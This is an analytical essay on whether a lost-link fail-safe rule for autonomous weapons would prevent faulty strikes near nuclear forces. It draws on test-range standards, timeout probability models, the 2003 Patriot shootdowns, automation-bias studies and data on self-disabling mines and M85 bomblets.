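Self-destruction is the hardest option to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. An explosion above a nuclear site could convince the other side that an attack had begun, even if the weapon was destroying itself to prevent one. Debris is another problem. The Range Commanders Council requires that debris not endanger any protected area, even in the worst expected wind, and suggests that moving an aircraft's control surfaces to make it fall may be better than using explosives. Test ranges can do this because they clear people from a hazard area beforehand, which an armed force can't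 do beneath a weapon over enemy territory.

To reduce the risk of nuclear escalation, the weapon should probably disarm its warhead first, then leave the vicinity of any known nuclear site, and then land or return. It needs reliable navigation and a good map to do this. Mobile missile launchers won't be on the map, so even a well-designed weapon might come down beside one.

### What test ranges require

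Termination systems on US ranges must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, or no more than one failure in a thousand uses, with 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate this by trials alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row, since 0.999ⁿ falls to 5 per cent when n is roughly 3,000, and destroying that many missiles would be too expensive.

The Council therefore treats the requirement as met if a system follows its design rules and passes its tests. The figure of 0.999 is a prediction based on good engineering, and says little about how often these systems have actually worked. (The record of weapons that were supposed to disable themselves is considerably worse.)

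The tests are still demanding. A typical electronic component for a single flight goes through 24 temperature cycles spanning at least −34°C to 71°C to qualify its design. Firing units normally have to work at least 1,000 times. If a manufacturer stops making a component for more than three years, it has to qualify the component again. No single failure may stop the whole system from working, so there are usually two separate sets of equipment, each with its own batteries and cables.

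Engineers also have to test the fail-safe by simulating faults and checking that it responds correctly. They do this when they qualify the design, accept each unit and check the complete system. A similar test for an autonomous weapon would cut the signal during a simulated attack and confirm that the warhead became safe. This test would be especially useful while the targeting computer was frozen or overloaded.

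Ranges' rules for a lost command signal depend on the vehicle. An aircraft without an autopilot must become unstable and fall within the hazard area. An aircraft with an autopilot must have a dedicated termination link, and if that link fails, the aircraft must remain within the hazard area. Some designs end the flight only when both the ordinary control link and the termination link are lost. The Council warns that a fault might prevent such a system from detecting the loss, in which case the fail-safe would never operate.

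Needless terminations can also be acceptable, provided the vehicle's owners estimate how likely they are, accept the risk to the mission and show that people and property would be protected. This is reasonable on a range, where a needless termination means losing the vehicle and perhaps delaying the programme. In war, a needless shutdown could lead the owner to lose a battle, or leave a disabled weapon where it causes a crisis.

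Radio conditions on a range are also much better. Across 95 per cent of directions around the vehicle, the command signal must be at least 12 decibels stronger (about 16 times as powerful) than the receiver needs. The ranges assign the frequencies and can coordinate other transmissions nearby. The first control equipment for the encrypted system, which NASA accepted as operational in March 2010, supported only one vehicle per mission. A commander with a swarm of several hundred weapons would need a separate signal for each, or a shared signal, which an enemy would gain more by forging.

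An armed force could copy a range's electronics and tests, but not its cleared ground or quiet radio spectrum. Even equipment with a reliability of 0.999 would prevent a faulty attack only if the link was down at the time.

### How long should the weapon wait?

A short timeout limits how far a weapon can travel without supervision, but it also shuts down working weapons whose links would soon have recovered. The example below uses invented figures to show the size of this trade-off.

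Take a drone that flies at 50 m/s on a two-hour mission. Its link drops out at random, six times an hour on average, and the outages last 20 seconds on average. Assume that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones are increasingly rare. If λ is the rate of outages, T the length of the mission, m the average outage and τ the timeout, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is

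1 − exp(−λT × e^(−τ/m)).

The drone has an average of 12 outages during its mission. With a timeout of 60 seconds, about 5 per cent (e⁻³) of outages last long enough to trigger the fail-safe. That makes 0.6 shutdowns per mission on average, and a 45 per cent chance of at least one. With a timeout of 180 seconds, only about one outage in 8,000 lasts long enough, and the chance of at least one shutdown falls to 0.15 per cent.

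| Timeout | Distance flown before the timeout | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.5 km | 93% |
| 60 seconds | 3 km | 45% |
| 90 seconds | 4.5 km | 12% |
| 120 seconds | 6 km | 3% |
| 180 seconds | 9 km | 0.15% |

An armed force would find it hard to accept a system that disabled nearly half of its working drones, so it would probably want a timeout of at least two minutes. The extra time increases the danger to the other side, because a drone that can fly three times as far in any direction, 9 km instead of 3 km, can reach nine times as much ground.

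Safety staff on a test range know where the towns are, so they can choose a timeout that stops a vehicle before it reaches one. Planners of a military attack don't know where all the enemy's mobile launchers are, so they can't calculate a safe distance in the same way.

Using two timeouts would help considerably. After 10 seconds without contact, the drone would disarm its warhead but keep flying, and an operator could rearm it if contact returned. It would land or go home only after 180 seconds without contact. With the same pattern of outages, the drone would fly at most about 500 m with a live warhead and no contact. The link would have been down for more than 10 seconds during only about 2 per cent of the mission time, so the drone would be disarmed for little more than that if operators rearmed it promptly. The chance of losing the drone needlessly would still be 0.15 per cent. A rule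 requiring immediate and permanent inactivation would prohibit this design.

All these figures assume that outages are short and unrelated to one another, as they might be when a drone passes behind a hill. Under an exponential distribution, an outage that has already lasted a minute is still likely to end within another 20 seconds or so. But under sustained jamming, an outage lasts until the jammer stops or the drone leaves its range, so a minute without contact may mean that many more will follow.

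Suppose the same drone also has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a jammer that blocks its link for 20 minutes. Lengthening the timeout from 60 to 180 seconds cuts the chance of a shutdown from about 62 to 30 per cent, but lengthening it to 15 minutes barely reduces it further. The drone would need a timeout of over 20 minutes to avoid shutting down during the jamming, and it could fly 60 km in that time.

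Jamming can also affect many weapons at once. With a timeout of 180 seconds, the owner of 100 drones would usually lose none of them to ordinary outages on a mission, but would lose all 100 if a jammer covered the whole area for longer than the timeout. Whether those shutdowns are needless depends on the rule's purpose. The drones may be working perfectly, but nobody can supervise them, which is the situation Klare and Liang want to prevent.

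## Which faulty strikes would it prevent?

A lost-link fail-safe disables a weapon only when communications are lost, so the number of faulty strikes it would prevent depends on how often the link is down when a weapon is about to make a dangerous mistake. When the link is working, operators have to catch the mistake.

### When faults and lost links coincide

Losing the communications link can itself cause a faulty strike, even if nothing in the drone is broken. Suppose that every few minutes a drone receives an updated list of places it must not attack. If the link fails, the drone keeps using the old list and may attack a site that its owners have since marked as nuclear. The fail-safe would prevent this strike as long as the timeout expired before the attack.

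A single cause, such as a failing power supply or a shell fragment, can also disable the radio and the targeting together. How often this happens depends on the design. Giving the radio its own battery and processor is good engineering, but it makes these shared failures rarer, so fewer of the dangerous faults will trigger the fail-safe.

In other cases the fault and the lost link are unrelated. For example, a drone's software might mistake a nuclear missile launcher for a conventional one while a hill happens to be blocking the link. The fail-safe prevents such a strike only if the link has already been down for longer than the timeout. In the earlier example of a drone with six short outages an hour, the link had been down for more than 10 seconds during about 2 per cent of the mission, so a fail-safe with a 10-second timeout would prevent about one in fifty of these strikes. Jamming would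 raise that share, possibly by a lot, because an enemy is likely to put jammers near the places it most wants to defend.

A permanent shutdown would prevent more of the unrelated mistakes, because a drone that has shut down can't make one later in the mission. With a 60-second timeout, the drones in that example would spend about a quarter of their planned flying time shut down. The rule would therefore prevent about a quarter of these mistakes and a quarter of the attacks that the owner wanted, as would flying a quarter fewer drones.

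The table sorts the faults that Klare and Liang describe in the Arms Control Association brief, with the outdated list added.

| Fault | Why the link might be down | Would the fail-safe stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated list of protected sites | The lost link causes the error | Usually |
| Mechanical failure | The same failure may disable the radio | Sometimes |
| Defect in the recognition software | Coincidence or jamming | Rarely, unless jamming is heavy |
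| Poisoned training data | Coincidence or jamming | Rarely, unless jamming is heavy |
| Wrong order from decision-support software | The order needs a working link to arrive | Almost never |

Klare and Liang want the rule to reduce strikes caused by "faulty AI". Software defects and poisoned data fit that description best, but there is little reason to expect either to cut off communications. A mechanical failure is more likely to disable the radio too, but it has less to do with AI.

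The share of dangerous faults in which the link is down depends on the mix of fault types. Suppose that 70 per cent of dangerous faults are software errors, 20 per cent are mechanical and 10 per cent are wrong orders, and that the link is down in 5 per cent of the software errors, half of the mechanical failures and none of the wrong orders. The link would then be down in 13.5 per cent of all dangerous faults, and about three-quarters of those would be mechanical. These figures are invented, but the total would exceed half only if jamming or mechanical failures were very common.

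### A simple model

Let q be the share of dangerous faults in which the link goes down early enough for the fail-safe to act. Let r be the chance that the fail-safe then works, which combines the earlier terms for detection and inactivation. Let s be the chance that an operator with a live link stops the strike.

Without the rule, a fault leads to a strike if the link is down, or if the link is up and the operator doesn't stop the weapon. The probability is

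q + (1 − q)(1 − s).

With the rule, a strike that begins with the link down also needs the fail-safe to fail, so the probability becomes

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − s).

The difference is qr. The table below uses invented values of q and s and assumes that r is 0.95 throughout, though real devices may do worse.

| q | s | Strikes per 100 faults, no rule | Strikes per 100 faults, with rule | Reduction |
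|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 82 | 72.5 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 65 | 36.5 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 37 | 8.5 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90 | 14 | 84% |

In both rows where q is 0.3, the fail-safe prevents 28.5 strikes per 100 faults. The percentage reduction is larger when operators are better only because there are fewer faulty strikes to begin with. The product qr is therefore a better measure of how much danger the rule removes.

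When q is low, better supervision prevents more faulty strikes than the fail-safe does. In the first row, the fail-safe prevents 9.5 strikes per 100 faults, while raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 would prevent 27. Klare and Liang call for both measures but don't say which would prevent more.

The model assumes that, without the rule, a weapon always continues its attack after losing its link. This overstates the rule's benefit, because some uncrewed aircraft already return home when they lose theirs. If half of the weapons would have stopped anyway, the reduction in the second row falls from 44 per cent to about 28 per cent.

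A longer timeout lowers both q and s. If a weapon attacks after the link fails but before the timeout expires, neither the operator nor the fail-safe can stop it. The model counts such cases in the 1 − q group, where they lower the average value of s.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Human operators did not prevent two faulty Patriot attacks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

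A Patriot battery began to track the Tornado as it came in to land at an air base in Kuwait, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the Patriot crew. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence.

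By then, a descending Tornado had met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered many types from around the world and not just the ones Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Patriot treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the target was hostile, so the fault made the battery more likely to fire.

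The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard to justify if the target had really been a missile.

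US Central Command investigated separately and reached a narrower conclusion. It blamed the identification failure on the aircraft and found that the crew that fired had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If both inquiries are right, the crew killed two allies while doing what its army expected. An operator who follows the rules can't be relied on to stop a faulty strike when those rules favour firing.

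Less is public about the F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two Patriot batteries mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers broke standard launch procedures. The published summary it relied on gave no further detail. In another incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response, even though the battery had not fired.

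A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, apparently successfully each time. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

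The task force found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but operators would also have needed different skills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a July 2003 briefing that crews had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their ability to keep track of other aircraft.

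A lost-link fail-safe would almost certainly not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew were in contact with their own launchers. But the battery's link to its headquarters was poor. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor link may also have made it harder to get the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

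A rule could have required the battery to stop firing whenever it lacked a full data link to headquarters. That would have been much stricter than Klare and Liang's rule, which concerns contact between a weapon and its controllers. It would also have left the battery unable to defend itself or the troops nearby. The case shows that people can be in contact with a weapon and still be badly informed.

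The chain of causes is also a reason to be careful with the model. In an MIT thesis on the Tornado accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in arguing that such calculations often treat connected failures as independent. In that accident, poor communications made the crew less able to catch the error. If the same is true of autonomous weapons, s will be lowest when the link is working badly but hasn't yet failed, and a single average value won't show this.

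McCarthy's safety requirements also include that operators must be able to end an engagement after launch. This gives a crew a few more seconds to correct a mistake. The operators of a drone that flies for an hour before it attacks might have much longer, provided they realise something is wrong.

These two shootdowns are not enough to estimate s. Investigators study the errors that operators failed to catch, and there is no public count of the false alarms that Patriot crews correctly ignored. If crews acted on two false alarms, s was 0.98 if they ignored 98 others, but only 0.5 if they ignored two.

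Such errors did not end in 2003. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both pilots ejected safely. *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* (Fabey) gives US Central Command's account from the same day, which doesn't establish whether automation played any part.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that it could lead people to surrender their judgement to a machine in a crisis, and the Patriot cases are consistent with that warning. Two recent experiments with military participants found less automation bias than expected.

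*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

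Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In a regression limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences in background, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

The value of s may be lower than the 0.92 this experiment suggests, because the cadets had already studied the picture and given their own answer before they saw the advice, and every trial required a decision. Someone supervising 50 drones for several hours has no such prompt. The dangerous error in that job is to miss a fault because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission and acknowledge that their experiment couldn't measure it.

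Even in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets identified only 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. An operator who doubts the machine but can't tell one missile launcher from another won't stop many mistaken attacks.

For the other experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers used more realistic equipment. They built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to accept a machine's advice, especially when a strike would harm many civilians. The abstract appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

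In a study by Yahli Shereshevsky and his colleagues, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations (Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*).

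Evidence from combat is disputed. A commenter on Schneier's post cited press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some suggestions from a targeting system, Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether the study's participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

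These experiments are reassuring mainly for weapons that need a person's approval before each attack, because a sceptical operator can prevent a strike by doing nothing. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless someone stops it, so a sceptical operator has to notice the error and act. Scepticism might still help if it leads operators to watch more closely.

An operator's distrust of the system can also cause a faulty strike. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The model has no term for operators who override a correct system and strike the wrong target, so it somewhat overstates the value of a live link.

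Operators may supervise weapons less well as the weapons become more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the number of dangerous faults by 90 per cent, but complacency lowers s from 0.5 to 0.25. With q at 0.1 and the fail-safe in place, faulty strikes would fall by 85 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent expected if s stayed the same. The weapons would still be much safer, but supervision would contribute less to that safety.

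### What data would settle the values?

No public data establish the value of q or s. Little is published even about fatal accidents. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out, and then only in summary. Nobody can calculate the values by inspecting a weapon's software either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it occurs.

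To estimate q, armed forces would need a record of each dangerous malfunction, including near misses, showing the state of the link from the start of the fault until the attack happened or was cancelled. If q were 0.3, about 80 records would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. The records would have to come from conditions like those near an adversary's nuclear forces. Records of a thousand malfunctions on a quiet test range would be of very little use for estimating q in a war with heavy jamming.

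Estimating s would require long, mostly uneventful exercises in which supervisors didn't know when a fault was coming. The organisers could insert a false target once every few days and count how often supervisors stopped the attack in time. They would need to vary how many weapons each supervisor oversaw and how many seconds were left when the error became visible. An exercise with a fault every ten minutes would keep supervisors alert and so overstate how often they would stop a faulty attack.

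### When would the rule be worth having?

The strikes that the rule prevents have to outweigh any danger that it creates, for example by giving adversaries a new reason to jam. Let N be the number of dangerous faults that would occur during a war, p the chance that one strike on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war, and A the probability of nuclear war that the rule adds by changing how states behave. When these probabilities are small, the rule reduces the overall risk if

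N × q × r × p > A.

Suppose N is 10, p is one in a thousand, q is 0.3 and r is 0.95. The rule would then prevent 2.85 strikes on average and reduce the risk by about 0.29 percentage points. The rule would be worth having only if it added less risk than that. If q were 0.1 instead, the limit would fall to about 0.1 percentage points.

The operator's success rate, s, doesn't appear in this condition because operators and the fail-safe deal with different faults. But s matters if the rule changes how well people supervise. Operators who think the fail-safe will protect them might pay less attention. A fall of d in s adds (1 − q)d strikes per fault, which cancels the benefit when d reaches qr/(1 − q). That is about 11 percentage points if q is 0.1 and about 41 if q is 0.3. If q is 0.8, no fall in s could cancel the benefit.

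Governments might also deploy more autonomous weapons near nuclear forces because the rule made the weapons seem safer. In the first row of the model's table, where q is 0.1 and s is 0.2, a 13 per cent increase in N would cancel the rule's benefit. Where q is 0.3 and s is 0.5, it would take a 78 per cent increase.

Faulty strikes may be more dangerous when the link is down than when it is up, which favours the rule. The owner has no recent data from the weapon, so it may take longer to discover and explain the error. The link is also more likely to be down during heavy fighting, when the other side is least inclined to believe that a strike was an accident. If such strikes were three times as likely to lead to nuclear war, the rule could add three times as much risk of its own without raising the total.

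## How reliably have weapons disabled themselves in the past?

The model in the previous section assumed that the fail-safe works 95 per cent of the time once the link is down. For more than a century, armed forces have used weapons that are supposed to disable themselves, mainly mines and small bombs. In the best-documented case, the weapons failed to do so about ten times as often as their makers and owners had claimed.

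### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

The oldest legal requirement that weapons disable themselves is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers naval mines that explode on contact. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

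The one-hour limit works like a timeout. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that a state typically has no control over a drifting mine after deploying it, so the hour starts when the mine is laid. A mine drifting at 0.5 m/s would travel 1.8 km in that time, but a drone flying at 50 m/s would travel 180 km, so aircraft would need a much shorter limit.

An anchored mine's mooring cable does roughly the same job as a communications link. While the cable holds, the mine stays where its owner put it, and if the cable breaks, the mine has to disarm. A broken cable is easier for a machine to detect than a lost radio signal, and an enemy can't fake an intact cable from a distance.

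Disputes about compliance began within weeks of the outbreak of the First World War. On 23 August 1914 the British Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines on trade routes and said that the mines did not become harmless as the Hague Convention required. The Admiralty was not a neutral source, since the same statement, reproduced in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), reserved the right to retaliate. In September, Italy protested to Austria after floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. The Naval Submarine League, a US association, considers the Hague rules largely unenforceable, and impractical for any navy that wanted mines to give it an advantage.

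Sir Ernest Satow, a British delegate at The Hague, warned that if a mine sank a neutral ship at the start of a war, diplomats would probably be unable to resolve the crisis. He objected to how widely states would be allowed to lay mines, so a device that disarmed drifting mines would have addressed only part of his concern.

The Convention also binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent has joined it, and only 28 states ratified it (Plotnikov, 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*). Plotnikov finds no grounds to believe that Russia is a party, and Ukraine's position is ambiguous. He argues that the principles behind the rules bind both countries anyway and could extend to maritime drones that behave like mines.

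### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

Russia and Ukraine have probably both laid mines in the Black Sea since February 2022, and some have drifted. In March 2022, Russia's security service said that 420 mines laid by Ukrainian forces had broken loose in a storm. Ukraine called this disinformation and blamed Russia (Hacaloglu, Colak and Sahinkaya, *Amid Russia-Ukraine War, Turkey Worries About Floating Mines in Black Sea*, 2022). Ukraine insists that Russia released the mines deliberately, while Russia blames bad weather (RAND, *The Drifting Menace*, 2022). By 8 April, Turkish divers had defused three mines in Turkish waters.

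Patrols had confirmed 105 floating mines by September 2024, and a mine damaged a cargo ship in December 2023 (James Madison University's *Mines in Black Sea Pose Ongoing Threat For Commercial Shipping* (2024)). Plotnikov lists earlier incidents, including the sinking of the Estonian cargo ship Helt near Odesa in March 2022 and damage to a Romanian minesweeper that September. A drifting mine was suspected in both cases.

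These figures don't measure how often the mines disarmed themselves, because a mine that has done so still floats and divers have to treat it as live. The explosions suggest that some mines stayed dangerous, but we don't know why. The disarming mechanism may have failed, someone may have disabled it, or the mine may never have had one. Plotnikov says that nobody outside the two armed forces knows whether the mines were built to become harmless.

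An expert quoted in JAMnews' *Russia has turned the Black Sea into a minefield* claims that these mines are designed to deactivate when the cable fails, but that Russia disables the mechanism. This is an unverified wartime accusation. If it is true, a better mechanism wouldn't have helped, because the owner didn't want it to work. The same could happen to a lost-link fail-safe that crews can switch off.

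### Numerical limits for land mines

The Hague rule set a time limit but no maximum failure rate. In 1996, states set a maximum failure rate for some land mines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The limits are strictest for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, because nobody can record exactly where each one lands.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), as published by the United Nations Mine Action Service, requires two mechanisms for disabling mines. Self-destruction must destroy at least 90 per cent of activated mines within 30 days. Self-deactivation disables a mine when something it needs, such as battery power, permanently runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

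If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, but no more than 10 should still work after four months. The Protocol sets no separate limit for the backup. If self-destruction only just meets its own limit, the backup's permitted failure rate follows from

P(both fail) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(backup fails | self-destruction fails),

which gives 0.001 = 0.1 × 0.01. The backup may therefore fail in 1 per cent of the mines that have not destroyed themselves.

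Using two mechanisms also reduces the number of tests needed. It takes roughly 3,000 successes in a row to show a limit of one failure in 1,000 directly. With two mechanisms, engineers would need only about 30 successes in a row to show a 10 per cent limit for one and 300 to show a 1 per cent limit for the other, each with 95 per cent confidence. But they can multiply the two limits to get one in 1,000 only if the mechanisms fail independently. If one mine in 200 had a manufacturing defect that defeated both, at least five in 1,000 would still work after 120 days, five times the limit, even if both mechanisms were otherwise perfect.

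A battery is a good backup to a mine's self-destruct mechanism because it only has to run out. If it runs out early, the self-destruct mechanism may fail, but a mine that needs the battery to explode will stop working too. A drone will also stop flying when its fuel or battery runs out, but usually long after it could have reached a target.

The Protocol's limits apply to the design and construction of mines, not to the number that deminers later find. States could also delay applying the limits to existing mines for up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol gives no figures and requires self-disabling mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

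One rule prohibits self-deactivating mines from carrying an anti-handling device (a trigger that responds to tampering) that can still work after the mine has deactivated. The same rule would suit drones well, because a drone that disarmed its warhead but kept a live charge to protect its electronics would still endanger whoever found it.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is a 292-gram bomblet developed by Israel Military Industries. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them over the target, where they should explode on impact. If the impact fuze fails, a slow-burning fuse should set off the bomblet a few seconds later. Israel Military Industries added this self-destruct device because so many older American bomblets had failed to explode.

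Several manufacturers and governments claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 per cent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares such claims with what deminers found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. King worked for a bomb-disposal company, Dullum for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

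Israel had not released data on how many shells it fired, so the researchers worked out how many had opened over each site from the empty casings and the separate base sections that fall to the ground when the shells open. Each shell held 49 bomblets. Clearance teams then searched on and below the surface for unexploded ones. The count also included bomblets that the Lebanese army had already destroyed, if someone could confirm where they had lain, and one bomblet at one site that had killed a goat.

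The researchers studied six sites in detail and had enough evidence to calculate a failure rate at three.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, at least 42 of at most 392 bomblets failed, or about 10.7 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about four unexploded. The figures exclude shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because the bomblets didn't cause those failures. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 unexploded bomblets. Including those bomblets would raise the failure rate at that site to 25 per cent.

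King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. Clearance organisations knew about these sites because someone had found unexploded bomblets there, so they would not have known about a site where every bomblet had exploded. At another site, a different organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a partial search, though it expected a full search to find more unexploded bomblets. The average for the whole war may therefore have been below 10 per cent.

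But even allowing for selection, the claimed failure rate of 1 per cent isn't credible. At that rate, a site with 196 bomblets would have about two failures, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a trillion if bomblets failed independently. A bad batch or unusually rough firing could have made many fail together, but armies have to expect both in war.

Conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and Israeli gun crews who were not under artillery fire. King and colleagues expect the M85 to do worse with older ammunition, less disciplined crews or softer ground.

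### Why the tests misled

Norway tested 9,408 M85 bomblets in 2006 and found 104 unexploded, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. The test was large and careful by the standards of the field, but it provided very little evidence about the self-destruct device's reliability. The bomblets landed on flat, hard gravel, which suits the impact fuze, so the device had few chances to act.

The self-destruct device set off 26 bomblets and failed in nine others, which had armed but not exploded. Its success rate was therefore 74 per cent across the 35 bomblets in which it was actually tested. With so few trials, a true rate anywhere from just under 60 to over 85 per cent would be consistent with the result. Success rates in earlier Norwegian tests were 70 to 80 per cent.

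The other 95 unexploded bomblets had never finished arming. The M85's self-destruct fuse lights only as part of the arming sequence, so anything that interrupts the sequence also disables the backup. For example, two bomblets might collide in the air, or one might damage another as they leave the shell. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either fuze is ready. Both fuzes also use the same detonator.

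The impact fuze therefore failed to set off 130 bomblets, and the self-destruct device destroyed 26 of them, or one in five. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent. Even a perfect device would have reduced it only to 1.01 per cent, because 95 of the 130 never armed and the device could not have worked on them.

The device may have done more good in Lebanon. About half of the unexploded bomblets there had armed. At sites where 10 per cent of bomblets failed, that is roughly 5 per cent of all those fired. If the device worked 74 per cent of the time, as in Norway, it would have destroyed another 14 per cent of the bomblets after their impact fuzes failed. Without it, about 24 per cent would have failed. This rough estimate assumes the device worked as well in war as on the range, but it suggests that a backup can prevent many failures and still leave far more unexploded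 bomblets than its makers promised.

Firing conditions also affected the failure rate. A stronger propellant charge makes a shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets. With the strongest charge used in the Norwegian test, 1.47 per cent failed. Some other armies, including Israel's, have guns that can fire the same type of shell at even higher speeds.

Some published figures also measured different things. The manufacturer's best figure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, counted only unexploded bomblets that had fully armed. King and colleagues calculated an equivalent rate of about 5 per cent for Lebanon, about 83 times as high. The British Ministry of Defence combined a 2.3 per cent result from a trial in Norway with a 0.74 per cent result from factory acceptance tests and reported 1.9 per cent overall.

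The manufacturer of a lost-link fail-safe could similarly count as failures either every weapon that stayed active after losing contact or only those that then attacked something. The second figure would be much lower and would depend heavily on whether there was anything nearby to attack.

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in 2025 (*Notice of Re-Release*), after Lithuania left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Lithuania had argued that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now reduce the danger to civilians. The organisation replied that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. It campaigns against these weapons, so it has a stake in how newer models are judged, but the count from Lebanon doesn't depend on that judgement.

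### Why a working device may not be enough

Most of the bomblets that Israel fired into Lebanon were older American types with no self-destruct device. The UN-supported clearance centre there considered 25 per cent a realistic failure rate for all types together, which would have left about a million unexploded on the ground. The M85, which has a self-destruct device, failed noticeably less often than the older types. King and colleagues warn that differences in design, age or storage could also explain this, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the device.

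An M85 whose self-destruct device failed, or was never triggered, could still kill someone months later. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden.

In other cases a safety mechanism worked at first, but the weapon was still dangerous. If an M85 doesn't finish arming, a locking pin is supposed to keep it safe. Norwegian researchers collected unarmed bomblets from the 2006 tests and ran them in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling or transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 of 93 M85s did. A single light hammer blow could be enough to finish arming an inert bomblet.

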